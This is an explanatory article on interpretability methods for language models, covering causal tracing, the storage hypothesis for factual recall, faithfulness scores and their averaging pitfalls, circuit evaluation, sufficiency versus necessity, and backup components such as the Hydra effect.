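# Faithfulness and causality metrics for localising model knowledge with causal tracing

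## What causal tracing does

Causal tracing is a method for finding which parts of a language model matter when the model completes a factual statement. An experimenter damages the model's input so that the right answer becomes unlikely, restores one internal value to what it was before the damage, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Repeating this for many internal values gives a map of where recovery is large. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method under this name, and researchers have argued since then about what its maps reveal. Much of the argument concerns two kinds of score. Faithfulness is the share of the lost effect that a restoration recovers. Causality measures are a looser family of scores for how much the output changes when someone restores, removes or replaces part of a model.

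The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates each list. The list at token $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$, and each layer adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the attention module, which brings in information from token $i$ and the tokens before it, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small two-layer network that processes each token position separately. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the hidden state at a position is a running total of what earlier layers have contributed there. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

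In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. Meng and colleagues give the example (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer) on their project page. The prompt states the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the object.

### The three runs

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the expected next word is "Seattle".

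1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt. The experimenter records every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The rest of the prompt stays as it was, and the model runs normally from there.
3. In the restoration run, the model starts from noisy embeddings again. At one chosen token and one chosen layer, the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with its value from the clean run. Everything after that point runs without further interference.

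Meng and colleagues set the noise to three times the standard deviation of token embeddings, measured over a body of text, and repeated each trace with ten different draws of noise. The noise has to be this strong because at a much lower level, such as one standard deviation, the model mostly kept its answer, leaving almost nothing for a restoration to recover. The noise affects only the subject, so the words "is in downtown" still suggest a place name, and a model may keep giving "Seattle" some probability as a plausible guess.

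*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace for a nearly identical prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The subject takes up four tokens ("The", "Space", "Need", "le"), and adding noise to them cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

The later layers have to recompute after a restoration because the experiment tests what the rest of the network can do with the restored state. Holding all later activations at their corrupted values would prevent the clean state from affecting the output, while setting them all to their clean values would bring back the right answer whatever the chosen state contained. When the later layers recompute, the clean state has to affect the output despite the noisy states around it. The experimenter repeats this for every token and layer, producing a grid with one number for each combination.

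### Total and indirect effects

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct object $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h}[o]$ for its probability when the experimenter restores the hidden state $h$. Two differences follow:

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect (TE) is how much the damage lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect (IE) is how much that probability rises when one component is restored. A component is any part of the model that can be intervened on, such as a hidden state, an MLP layer, an attention head or a neuron. For the Space Needle prompt above, the total effect is 0.922. If restoring a hidden state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.501, the indirect effect of that state would be 0.5. Averaging over many facts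 gives the average total effect (ATE) and the average indirect effect (AIE).

These terms come from causal mediation analysis, which separates a cause's influence through an intermediate variable from its influence by other routes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin that has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the indirect effect, an experimenter would withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken while on it. Any change in recovery must then come through the aspirin. In causal tracing, the corrupted prompt corresponds to withholding the drug, the clean prompt to giving it, and the hidden state to the aspirin. The indirect effect is hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. It is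 easier to measure in a neural network because the experimenter can run the same model on both prompts and copy the hidden state from the clean run into the corrupted one.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, had already applied the idea to language models. In their worked example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "he" a probability of about 0.03 and "she" about 0.22. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these to 0.32 and 0.02. They measured the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio of "he" to "she", about 92.6 here, whereas causal tracing of facts uses the difference in probability. For the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set a neuron or an attention head to its value from the "man" prompt. They criticised earlier work because probing classifiers, small models trained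 to predict a property from a hidden state, can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. An intervention that shifts the output gives evidence of use.

Indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects sum to the total in linear systems, but a transformer isn't linear. Suppose the drug works only in combination with aspirin. A patient given only aspirin doesn't recover, so the indirect effect is zero. A patient given only the drug doesn't recover either, so the direct effect is zero too, yet both together cure the patient. A component of a language model can likewise matter only in combination with others and score zero in a trace. Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total for the top attention heads in GPT-2 small, which they called surprising. Even if that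 held everywhere, adding up the cells of a causal trace would make no sense, because the hidden state at layer 16 already contains the one at layer 15.

### Restoring several layers at once

That overlap is also why hidden states and individual modules need different treatment. Restoring a clean hidden state brings back the running total of all the layers below it, while restoring a clean MLP output brings back only one layer's addition. When Meng and colleagues restored single MLP or attention outputs, the effects were generally negligible, which suggested to them that the decisive information builds up over several layers. So they restored ten adjacent layers together, from four below a chosen layer to five above it, and plotted the result at the chosen layer.

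The tracing window is the number of layers restored together. Hase and colleagues use a window of five layers by default. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also restores several layers together when tracing facts in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

Restoring a window of layers reduces the resolution of the trace. With a ten-layer window, a peak at layer 17 reflects the joint effect of restoring layers 13 to 22, so it can't be attributed to layer 17 alone. Scores from different window sizes also aren't directly comparable, because a wider window restores more clean activations.

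### Results on GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They included only facts the model gets right, keeping a prompt if the model's own continuation named the correct object before any other capitalised word. The correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table below lists the main peaks. Its last row is the restored probability they report, 16.5%, minus the corrupted baseline.

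| What the experimenter restores | Token position | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP layers, centred on layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 |
| Ten attention layers, at their best | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention layers, centred on layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | about 8.0 |

Causal effects are strongest in two regions. The late site, at the end of the prompt in the upper layers, is expected because the model produces its answer from that position. The early site was the new finding. It lies in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle"), several words before the model has to name a city, and restoring a single hidden state there recovers a little under half of the lost probability on average. MLPs have the larger effect at the early site and attention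 at the late one. However, the table doesn't show that MLPs account for 6.6 of the 8.7 points at the early site. The 8.7 comes from restoring one hidden state and the 6.6 from restoring the outputs of ten MLP layers, and effects of this kind don't simply add up.

The averages also obscure a lot of variation between prompts. Picking the best MLP window separately for each prompt raises the average probability to 23.6%, close to the clean level, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed location. Some of that gap must come from peaks that fall in different places for different facts, and some from taking the maximum of many noisy values. The last subject token isn't always the important one. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for Madame de Montesson's place of death it was mainly "Madame".

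### The severed-MLP experiment and the storage hypothesis

A high score for a hidden state doesn't show how the network uses that state afterwards. To find out, Meng and colleagues repeated the traces with the MLPs at the subject token cut off from the restored state. They recorded the outputs of these MLPs in the corrupted run, then restored a clean hidden state at that token as before while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The clean state could still reach the output through the residual sum and attention. This is a version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, an effect that travels only along chosen routes, in this case those that avoid those MLPs.

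Severing the MLP modules removed the effect of restoring hidden states in the lowest layers but made little difference in higher layers. Severing the attention modules in the same way produced no such transition. This suggests that an early hidden state identifies the subject but still requires processing by the middle MLPs, while a later hidden state already contains what those MLPs added.

This led to the storage hypothesis of 2022, which holds that each middle-layer MLP takes in a representation of the subject and outputs remembered properties of that subject. These outputs would accumulate over the middle layers at the last subject token, and attention in the high layers would copy the sum to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well.

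Later work has confirmed parts of these findings. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) repeats the severing test on the larger GPT-J and again finds a large gap for MLPs and none for attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* finds an early MLP site and a late attention site in all four models it traces, although recall is more spread out in the diffusion models.

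The role of attention is less settled. GPT-J had a strong attention effect at the last subject token in its earliest layers. Because severing attention didn't shift the curve, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues concluded that attention was probably just assembling the subject's name there. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran both tests across 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models fitted the 2022 pattern. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, early attention layers had the high restoration scores, and severing them also changed very little. Choe and colleagues concluded instead that the severing test had failed to suppress attention. When they zeroed out module updates over five consecutive layers, they found that attention was more important than the MLPs in those models.

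The mechanics of a restoration run partly support their view of the test. The other subject tokens stay noisy, so attention at the last subject token draws largely on corrupted states, and freezing it can't change much. Finding no gap between the frozen and unfrozen runs is therefore weak evidence that attention does nothing for recall. But this doesn't show that attention layers store the facts in Qwen, since a model that can't assemble "Space Needle" from its tokens will fail to produce "Seattle" wherever the fact is stored.

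### Carrying, computing and storing

Claims about where a model "has" a fact can mean quite different things, and each needs its own evidence.

A hidden state carries the fact if it contains information that later layers can turn into "Seattle". Restoration tests this directly. Hase and colleagues similarly describe tracing as an estimate of how much information about the answer a representation contains.

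A module computes the fact if its output contains the information about Seattle and its input didn't already. A high restoration score doesn't establish this. A hidden state at layer 30 may carry "Seattle" only because MLPs around layers 13 to 19 put it there, and the attention modules at the late site may only copy it. The severing experiment does bear on computation, and it is fairly good evidence that the MLPs of GPT-2 XL compute the fact.

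Particular weights store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle if the link between the two resides in them, so that changing them in the right way would change the model's answer. Causal tracing doesn't examine or change weights, so its evidence for storage is indirect. The argument is that if an MLP receives only the identity of the subject and returns the subject's city, the city must have come from the MLP's parameters. This is plausible, but it depends on the input not already containing the city, which the averaged traces don't establish for any particular layer. Meng and colleagues treated storage as a hypothesis and tested it by changing weights with an editing method they named ROME.

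The same gap affects the case against localised storage. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that the subject's representation must pass through for the model to recall a fact. These sets are often sparse, with skipped layers, and the model can recall the same fact through several distinct routes. The paper concludes that facts are spread over the parameters of many layers. But its evidence on the routes comes from patching activations, which bears most directly on where the computation happens, so the conclusion about the weights is again an inference.

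## Faithfulness as the share of the clean effect recovered

An indirect effect of 0.05 is most of the damage if the noise removed 0.06 of probability, and very little of it if the noise removed 0.9. To put different facts on one scale, researchers divide the indirect effect by the total effect. The result is the faithfulness of the restored component:

$$F = \frac{P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h}[o] - P_*[o]}{P[o] - P_*[o]} = \frac{\text{IE}}{\text{TE}}$$

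Hase and colleagues use this formula as their "fractional" tracing effect. A score of 0 means that the restoration changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it brought back the full clean probability. In their Space Needle trace, where the noise cut "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, suppose that restoring some window of MLP layers raised it to 0.60 (an invented value). Then

$$F = \frac{0.60 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} = \frac{0.599}{0.922} \approx 0.65$$

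and the window recovers about 65% of what the noise took away.

The corrupted probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator because the noise rarely reduces the answer's probability to zero. If the score were the restored probability divided by the clean one, restoring nothing would give a score of 0.31 at the GPT-2 XL averages (8.47% corrupted, 27.0% clean).

### Scores below 0 and above 1

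The score can be negative or greater than 1. In a made-up example, the answer has a probability of 0.50 in the clean run and 0.20 in the corrupted run. If restoring a hidden state lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.14, the score is −0.06/0.30, or −0.2. If restoring a different state raises it from 0.20 to 0.56, the score is 0.36/0.30, or 1.2.

A score can be negative because a clean state surrounded by noisy ones is a combination that never occurs when the model processes ordinary text, and later layers may turn it into support for a different answer. Scores above 1 usually involve components that work against the right answer in the clean run. The noise disables both these and the helpful components, so restoring only the helpful ones brings back their signal without the usual opposition. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give this explanation in *Sparse Transformer* for circuits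 in a small language model they trained on children's stories. A circuit in that model can outscore the full model when the neurons they switched off were, on balance, suppressing the answer.

The range of possible scores depends on the fact. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible score is $(1 - P_*[o])/(P[o] - P_*[o])$ and the lowest is $-P_*[o]/(P[o] - P_*[o])$. For the Space Needle prompt these limits are 1.08 and −0.001, so the score can hardly leave the expected range. For a fact whose probabilities equal the GPT-2 XL averages, they are 4.9 and −0.46. The score has no such limits when it is computed from a logit difference (the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for a wrong one).

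Clipping the scores, by setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, can create an effect where there is none. If a state scores 0.2 on half the facts and −0.2 on the other half, its average is 0 before clipping and 0.1 after. Hase and colleagues take the highest score among the tokens at each layer to get one number per layer, which also hides harm. If one position has no effect and the rest make things worse, the layer scores 0.

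Clipping faithfulness at 1 makes an overshoot look like a perfect match. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit for one type of ambiguous sentence with a faithfulness of 3.48. Clipping reduces this to 1, although the circuit favours one reading far more strongly than the whole model does. A high score is desirable if the aim is to find components that help, but a circuit meant to reproduce what the model does is as far off at 1.4 as at 0.6.

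### Small denominators and two kinds of average

A second invented example uses a fact that the model predicts only weakly. Its clean probability is 0.06, its corrupted probability is 0.04, and restoring the same window raises the probability to 0.09.

| Fact | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Indirect effect | Total effect | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | 0.923 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.599 | 0.922 | 0.65 |
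| Second fact | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 |

The second fact scores almost four times as high, though the restoration added only 0.05 to its probability, against 0.599 for the first. Its score is also unstable. If another draw of noise had left the corrupted probability at 0.05 instead of 0.04, the score would be 4. At 0.07, the total effect would be negative and the score would be −2. Raising the corrupted probability of "Seattle" by the same 0.03 changes its score only from 0.65 to 0.64.

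This matters as soon as someone averages over facts. The mean of the two scores is 1.57, which suggests that the window more than restores the model's knowledge. Adding up the effects first and dividing afterwards gives (0.599 + 0.05)/(0.922 + 0.02), or 0.69. The second calculation is really a weighted average of the individual scores $F_i$, in which each fact counts in proportion to its total effect:

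$$\frac{\sum_i \text{IE}_i}{\sum_i \text{TE}_i} = \sum_i w_i F_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{TE}_i}{\sum_j \text{TE}_j}$$

Here the Space Needle fact has a weight of 98% and the second fact 2%. The ratio of sums therefore measures how much of the total lost probability was recovered, and facts the model predicts with high probability dominate it. The mean of ratios weights every fact equally, so it is closer to measuring recovery for a typical fact, but a few facts with tiny denominators can dominate it.

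The choice changes published results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who proposed the circuit, had averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing, and reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's value. When Miller and colleagues instead computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the result was substantially higher, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so a circuit that looks faithful on average can match the model poorly on many individual prompts.

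The ratio of sums can also be unstable, because total effects of opposite sign cancel. If the noise lowers the probability of one answer by 0.30 and raises that of another by 0.28, the summed total effect is only 0.02, and the ratio is as unstable as before. This should be rare when tracing facts, since researchers select facts that the model gets right, and the noise mostly lowers the probability of those answers.

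Reporting the median also limits the effect of extreme scores. If a third fact scores 0.5, the mean of the three scores is 1.22 but the median is 0.65. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers. It restores selected connections in a corrupted run and reports the median share of the gap recovered, with a magnitude-weighted version as a check. In 21 of its 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the judgment signal.

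Researchers can also drop weak examples beforehand. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) did this for a task in which GPT-2 small must name a word's category. They removed inputs where the model's preference for the right answer was below 0.1, because the task is hard for small models. This tends to keep denominators away from zero, but the score then covers only what the model knows well.

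Dividing the averages in Meng and colleagues' paper gives a ratio of sums. For the hidden state at layer 15 of the last subject token, it is 8.7/18.6, a faithfulness of about 47%. The same division gives 35% for the MLP window at the early site and 43% for the attention window at the late site. These three shares add up to 125%. They overlap because clean information restored at the early site then passes through the late site and counts towards both scores. One cell of the grid, the last token's final hidden state, always scores exactly 1 because the model computes its answer from that state alone.

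### Comparing models at matched confidence

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses the normalised effect to compare two masked diffusion models with two left-to-right models of similar size. It pairs LLaDA with LLaMA-3, and Dream with Qwen2.5, whose weights were Dream's starting point. The corruption gap varies widely between these models, so raw probability differences would be hard to compare. The paper computes the fraction recovered for each fact and then averages the fractions, which gives a mean of ratios.

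The source pool has 1,209 facts, and the experimenters trace each model only on the facts it answers correctly. For the diffusion models, they append a block of eight mask tokens to the prompt and read the answer's probability at the first one, in a single pass of the model. All four models share the early site, but the peaks there are much lower in the diffusion models than in the others.

Confidence alone could explain that. The average clean probability is 0.71 in LLaMA and 0.54 in LLaDA, and facts a model predicts with higher probability tend to give sharper traces. The study first splits each model's facts into thirds by clean probability. The peak stays at the same site in every third and is highest in the most confident one. In LLaDA, it rises from 17.7% in the least confident third to 31.0% in the most confident. Because the site doesn't change, the study treats differences in peak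 height as differences in the size of the effect.

It then sorts the facts into bins by clean probability and compares the paired models within each bin. It leaves out facts with a clean probability below 0.1 because the ratio becomes unstable there. The table gives the peak of the average curve, in percent, for four of the nine bins.

| Clean probability | LLaMA | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
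| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78 | 14 | 77 | 35 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 68 | 20 | 74 | 46 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

Across all nine bins, LLaDA reaches 18% to 57% of LLaMA's peak, and Dream reaches 41% to 72% of Qwen's. Differences in confidence therefore can't explain the whole gap. Some bins are small (LLaMA has only 32 facts between 0.2 and 0.3), but a difference that appears in every bin of both pairs is unlikely to be sampling noise.

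However, the matching controls only the clean probability, which is one of the two terms in the denominator. Suppose two models both start at 0.45, and the noise lowers one to 0.01 and the other to 0.30. A gain of 0.10 then scores 0.23 in the first model and 0.67 in the second. The cut-off at 0.1 has the same limitation, since a fact that drops from 0.12 to 0.11 passes it with a denominator of 0.01. Each model also answers a different set of facts correctly, so the bins match confidence but not the facts themselves.

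The study also concludes that recall in the diffusion models is spread across more layers and positions. A lower peak doesn't by itself show this. The peaks come from average curves, so they would also fall if each fact had one sharp site whose layer varied from fact to fact. GPT-2 XL shows some of this variation, since choosing the best MLP window for each prompt recovers much more than any fixed window. A low peak could also mean that recall needs several states together, and that restoring any one of them alone has little effect.

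The study's other checks concern where the effect lies. Zeroing the MLP outputs at the last subject token, ten layers at a time, ranked the layers almost exactly as tracing did, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. This is good evidence for the shared location, but it doesn't show how widely the effect is spread.

### High recovery without localisation

A high peak does not prove that the information is located at that site. If each of five token positions in a layer recovered 90% of the effect when restored alone, the trace would give no reason to prefer one over another. A site stands out by how much its score exceeds the scores elsewhere.

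Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, quantified this difference for CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Each test item pairs an image with a true and a false sentence, such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP's classification score $d$ is the true sentence's similarity to the image minus the false sentence's. They ran CLIP on the sentence without the negation, but replaced the activation at one layer and position with the one from the negated sentence. If this changed the similarity by $d^*$, the tracing effect is $d^*/d$, again a share of the full effect. Their main analysis used only items that CLIP classified correctly with $d$ above 1, which also keeps the denominator away from zero.

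They measure localisation in a layer by the standard deviation of these effects across positions from the negation onwards. Four invented layers show how this measure behaves.

| Share recovered at five positions | Highest share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

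The third layer has nearly the highest peak but no localisation. A weakness of the standard deviation is that it also depends on the size of the effect. In the second row, as in the first, a single position accounts for the entire effect, but the standard deviation is half as large because the effect is half as large. Dividing by the layer's mean effect would remove this dependence and give 2 in both cases. Comparing how widely recall is spread in two models would need a similar adjustment, since a weaker effect lowers the plain standard deviation even when its distribution over positions is the same.

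When the negation was in the false sentence, Quantmeyer and colleagues found high localisation in layers 0 to 3, where the effect was almost entirely at the word "no". Localisation dropped sharply at layer 4, remained low through the middle layers, and rose again in layers 9 to 12 as the effect gathered at the last position. The high values at both ends are partly due to the experimental setup and the architecture. The two sentences differ in a single word, so only that word's position can have any effect at the embedding layer. The encoder's output comes from the last position, so only that position can have any effect at the final layer. The middle layers don't have these constraints, and two positions there shared the effect about equally. When the negation was in the true sentence instead, the first subject word had its largest effect in the middle layers, and localisation there was higher.

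### Faithfulness of a circuit

Many researchers look for a circuit, a chosen set of components and connections that they propose as the part of the model producing a behaviour. To score one, they keep the circuit $C$ working and ablate everything else, which means replacing the other activations in order to remove their information. With $m$ for the performance measure, $M$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit, in which every component under test is ablated, the formula becomes

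$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The fully ablated model has replaced the corrupted run as the zero point, though the two can be the same, depending on the ablation. Hanna and colleagues run the model on a sentence such as "The keys on the cabinet" and give every connection outside the circuit its value from "The key on the cabinet". With an empty circuit, this is identical to running the model on the second sentence, so their zero point is a corrupted run, as in causal tracing. They looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of GPT-2 small's performance with 1% to 2% of its 32,491 connections.

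Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead replace each ablated activation with its average over a dataset, and average the numerator and denominator over examples before dividing. When they tested whether Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. They took their evaluation from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), in which fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance on the same kind of task. *Sparse Feature Circuits* measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, leaving the earlier layers intact. This makes it easier for a small circuit to score well, because it doesn't have to include the components that do the early processing.

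Some papers omit the zero point. Korznikov and colleagues divide the circuit's probability for the correct word by the full model's. In their example, the full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", and a circuit of 11 neurons scores 0.95. Without the probability of "eat" when every neuron is off, a reader can't tell how much of that 0.95 is due to the 11 neurons.

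A score of 1 also means only that the circuit and the full model have the same logit difference, which is how the benchmark *MIB* (2025) defines it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which takes its metrics from *MIB*, describes a score of 1 as identical behaviour to the full network, but the two can still produce different answers. Suppose the full model gives the right and wrong answers raw scores (logits) of 12 and 9, and the circuit gives them 5 and 2. The difference is 3 both times, but a third word that scores 8 in both would rank below the right answer in the full model and above it in the circuit.

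Some papers instead define faithfulness as a distance, so lower is better. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use the average difference between circuit and model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and reports the circuit's accuracy separately as "sufficiency". A faithfulness of 0.05 may therefore be excellent as a distance, but it is close to failure as a share recovered.

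Circuits, like single sites, need to be compared with alternatives, because a score of 0.9 means little if most sets of the same number of connections reach it too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit scores higher than all 100 of its random sets.

### Restoring a site and isolating a circuit

Faithfulness can be measured by restoring a component in a corrupted run or by isolating a circuit in a clean run, and in both cases a score of 1 means that performance matches the full model's. Miller and colleagues point out that information travels differently in the two procedures. After a restoration, the clean signal can spread through any part of the model, including parts nobody selected, whereas isolating a circuit replaces all activations outside it with corrupted ones, so the clean signal can reach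 the output only through the circuit.

The difference is clear in a model with two components. Component A looks up the city, and component B copies A's result to the end of the prompt. The model has no other route to the answer.

| Chosen components | Restored in a corrupted run | Kept in a clean run, the rest ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Restoring A is enough because B then recomputes its output and copies the right city. In the isolation test, keeping only A fails because B is held at its corrupted value. Keeping only B fails because B has to compute its output from its inputs, and A now gives it the wrong city. Restoring B instead sets its output to the value recorded in the clean run, regardless of what A does. Hanna and colleagues likewise note that in their procedure, an activation inside the circuit isn't the one from the clean run, since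 its inputs may be partly corrupted.

The restoration score tests whether clean information at a site is enough to recover the answer when activations elsewhere in the model can change in response. Isolation tests whether the chosen parts can produce the answer without clean information from anywhere else. The 47% for a hidden state in GPT-2 XL and the 87% for the name-completing circuit come from different tests, so the higher figure doesn't make that circuit a better account of its behaviour.

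## Causality measures from restoring, removing and replacing components

In this literature, "causality" refers to at least three different measurements, and a component can score 100% on one and zero on another.

The simplest causality measure is the indirect effect, not divided by the total effect. For a single fact, it ranks components exactly as faithfulness does, because faithfulness divides every component's indirect effect by the same total effect. If a paper reports this number as "causality" alongside faithfulness, both results come from the same experiment, expressed on different scales.

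The removal effect comes from a different experiment. The experimenter starts with the clean run, destroys the information in component $h$, and records how far the answer's probability falls:

$$\text{RE} = P[o] - P_{\text{ablate}\,h}[o]$$

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists several ways to destroy the information: overwriting the activation with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on another input. If the new value comes from the corrupted run, dividing the removal effect by the total effect gives the share of the effect lost. This share is on the same scale as faithfulness because both experiments then have the same two endpoints.

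The last measurement is the success rate of interchange interventions. In each one, the experimenter replaces an activation with its value from a different prompt, and the intervention succeeds if the model's output changes to an answer predicted in advance.

Papers also use different terms. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call restoring a clean activation "denoising" and inserting a corrupted one "noising". McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use "total effect" and "indirect effect" differently from causal tracing. Their total effect is the removal effect, and their indirect effect is the part of a component's influence that passes through later components.

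### Sufficiency and necessity

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, that work in parallel. Its answer has a probability of 0.9 when the components supply the information required for the output and 0.1 when they don't, so the total effect is 0.8. In one version of the model either component is enough, while in the other both are required.

| Version | Probability with A restored in the corrupted run | Share recovered | Probability with A removed from the clean run | Share lost |
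|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 100% | 0.9 | 0% |
| Both are needed | 0.1 | 0% | 0.1 | 100% |

The numbers for B are the same. An experimenter who only removes single components would conclude that neither A nor B matters in the first version, and one who only restores single components would conclude the same about the second. If A and B each contributed 0.4 and the contributions added up, both experiments would give 50%.

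Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first version as an OR gate and the second as an AND gate. In their terms, restoration tests whether a component is sufficient to bring back the behaviour, and removal tests whether it is necessary to maintain it; neither property implies the other.

The two experiments are closely related, though. Corrupting A in the clean run leaves A corrupted and B clean, and restoring B in the corrupted run leaves the model in exactly the same state. So if $R(A)$ is the share lost by removing A and $F(B)$ is the share recovered by restoring B, then

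$$R(A) = 1 - F(B)$$

This holds when A and B are the only components that matter, neither feeds into the other, and the removal uses values from the corrupted run. Similarly, an isolated circuit's faithfulness is 1 minus the share lost by removing everything outside the circuit, so it is a removal score for the rest of the model.

A component can be sufficient when restored even though its clean value depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer maps the two words to "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Removing components shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are all necessary. Only the neuron is sufficient when restored alone. Restoring the head doesn't help because the embedding of "Peace" is still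 wrong, whereas the neuron's clean value already contains the results of the earlier steps.

The choice of experiment also affects automated searches for circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a search that restores components one at a time and discards any whose restoration makes no difference, but leaves them at their clean values. In an AND gate with inputs A and B, restoring A changes nothing, so the search discards A. Restoring B then brings back the answer, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead, so the circuit includes only half of the mechanism, and the search order determines which half.

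### Backup components

A removal effect is easiest to interpret if the rest of the network behaves as before, but in language models it often doesn't. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They computed each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer by passing the layer's output through the final matrix that turns hidden states into logits. They then removed the layer by replacing its output with values from other prompts, and measured how far the answer's logit fell.

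For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though removal can also disrupt later layers. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that directly contributes 2 logits would then lower the logit by only about 0.6.

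The circuit that completes "John bought flowers for" with "Mary" shows the same problem more clearly. Three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

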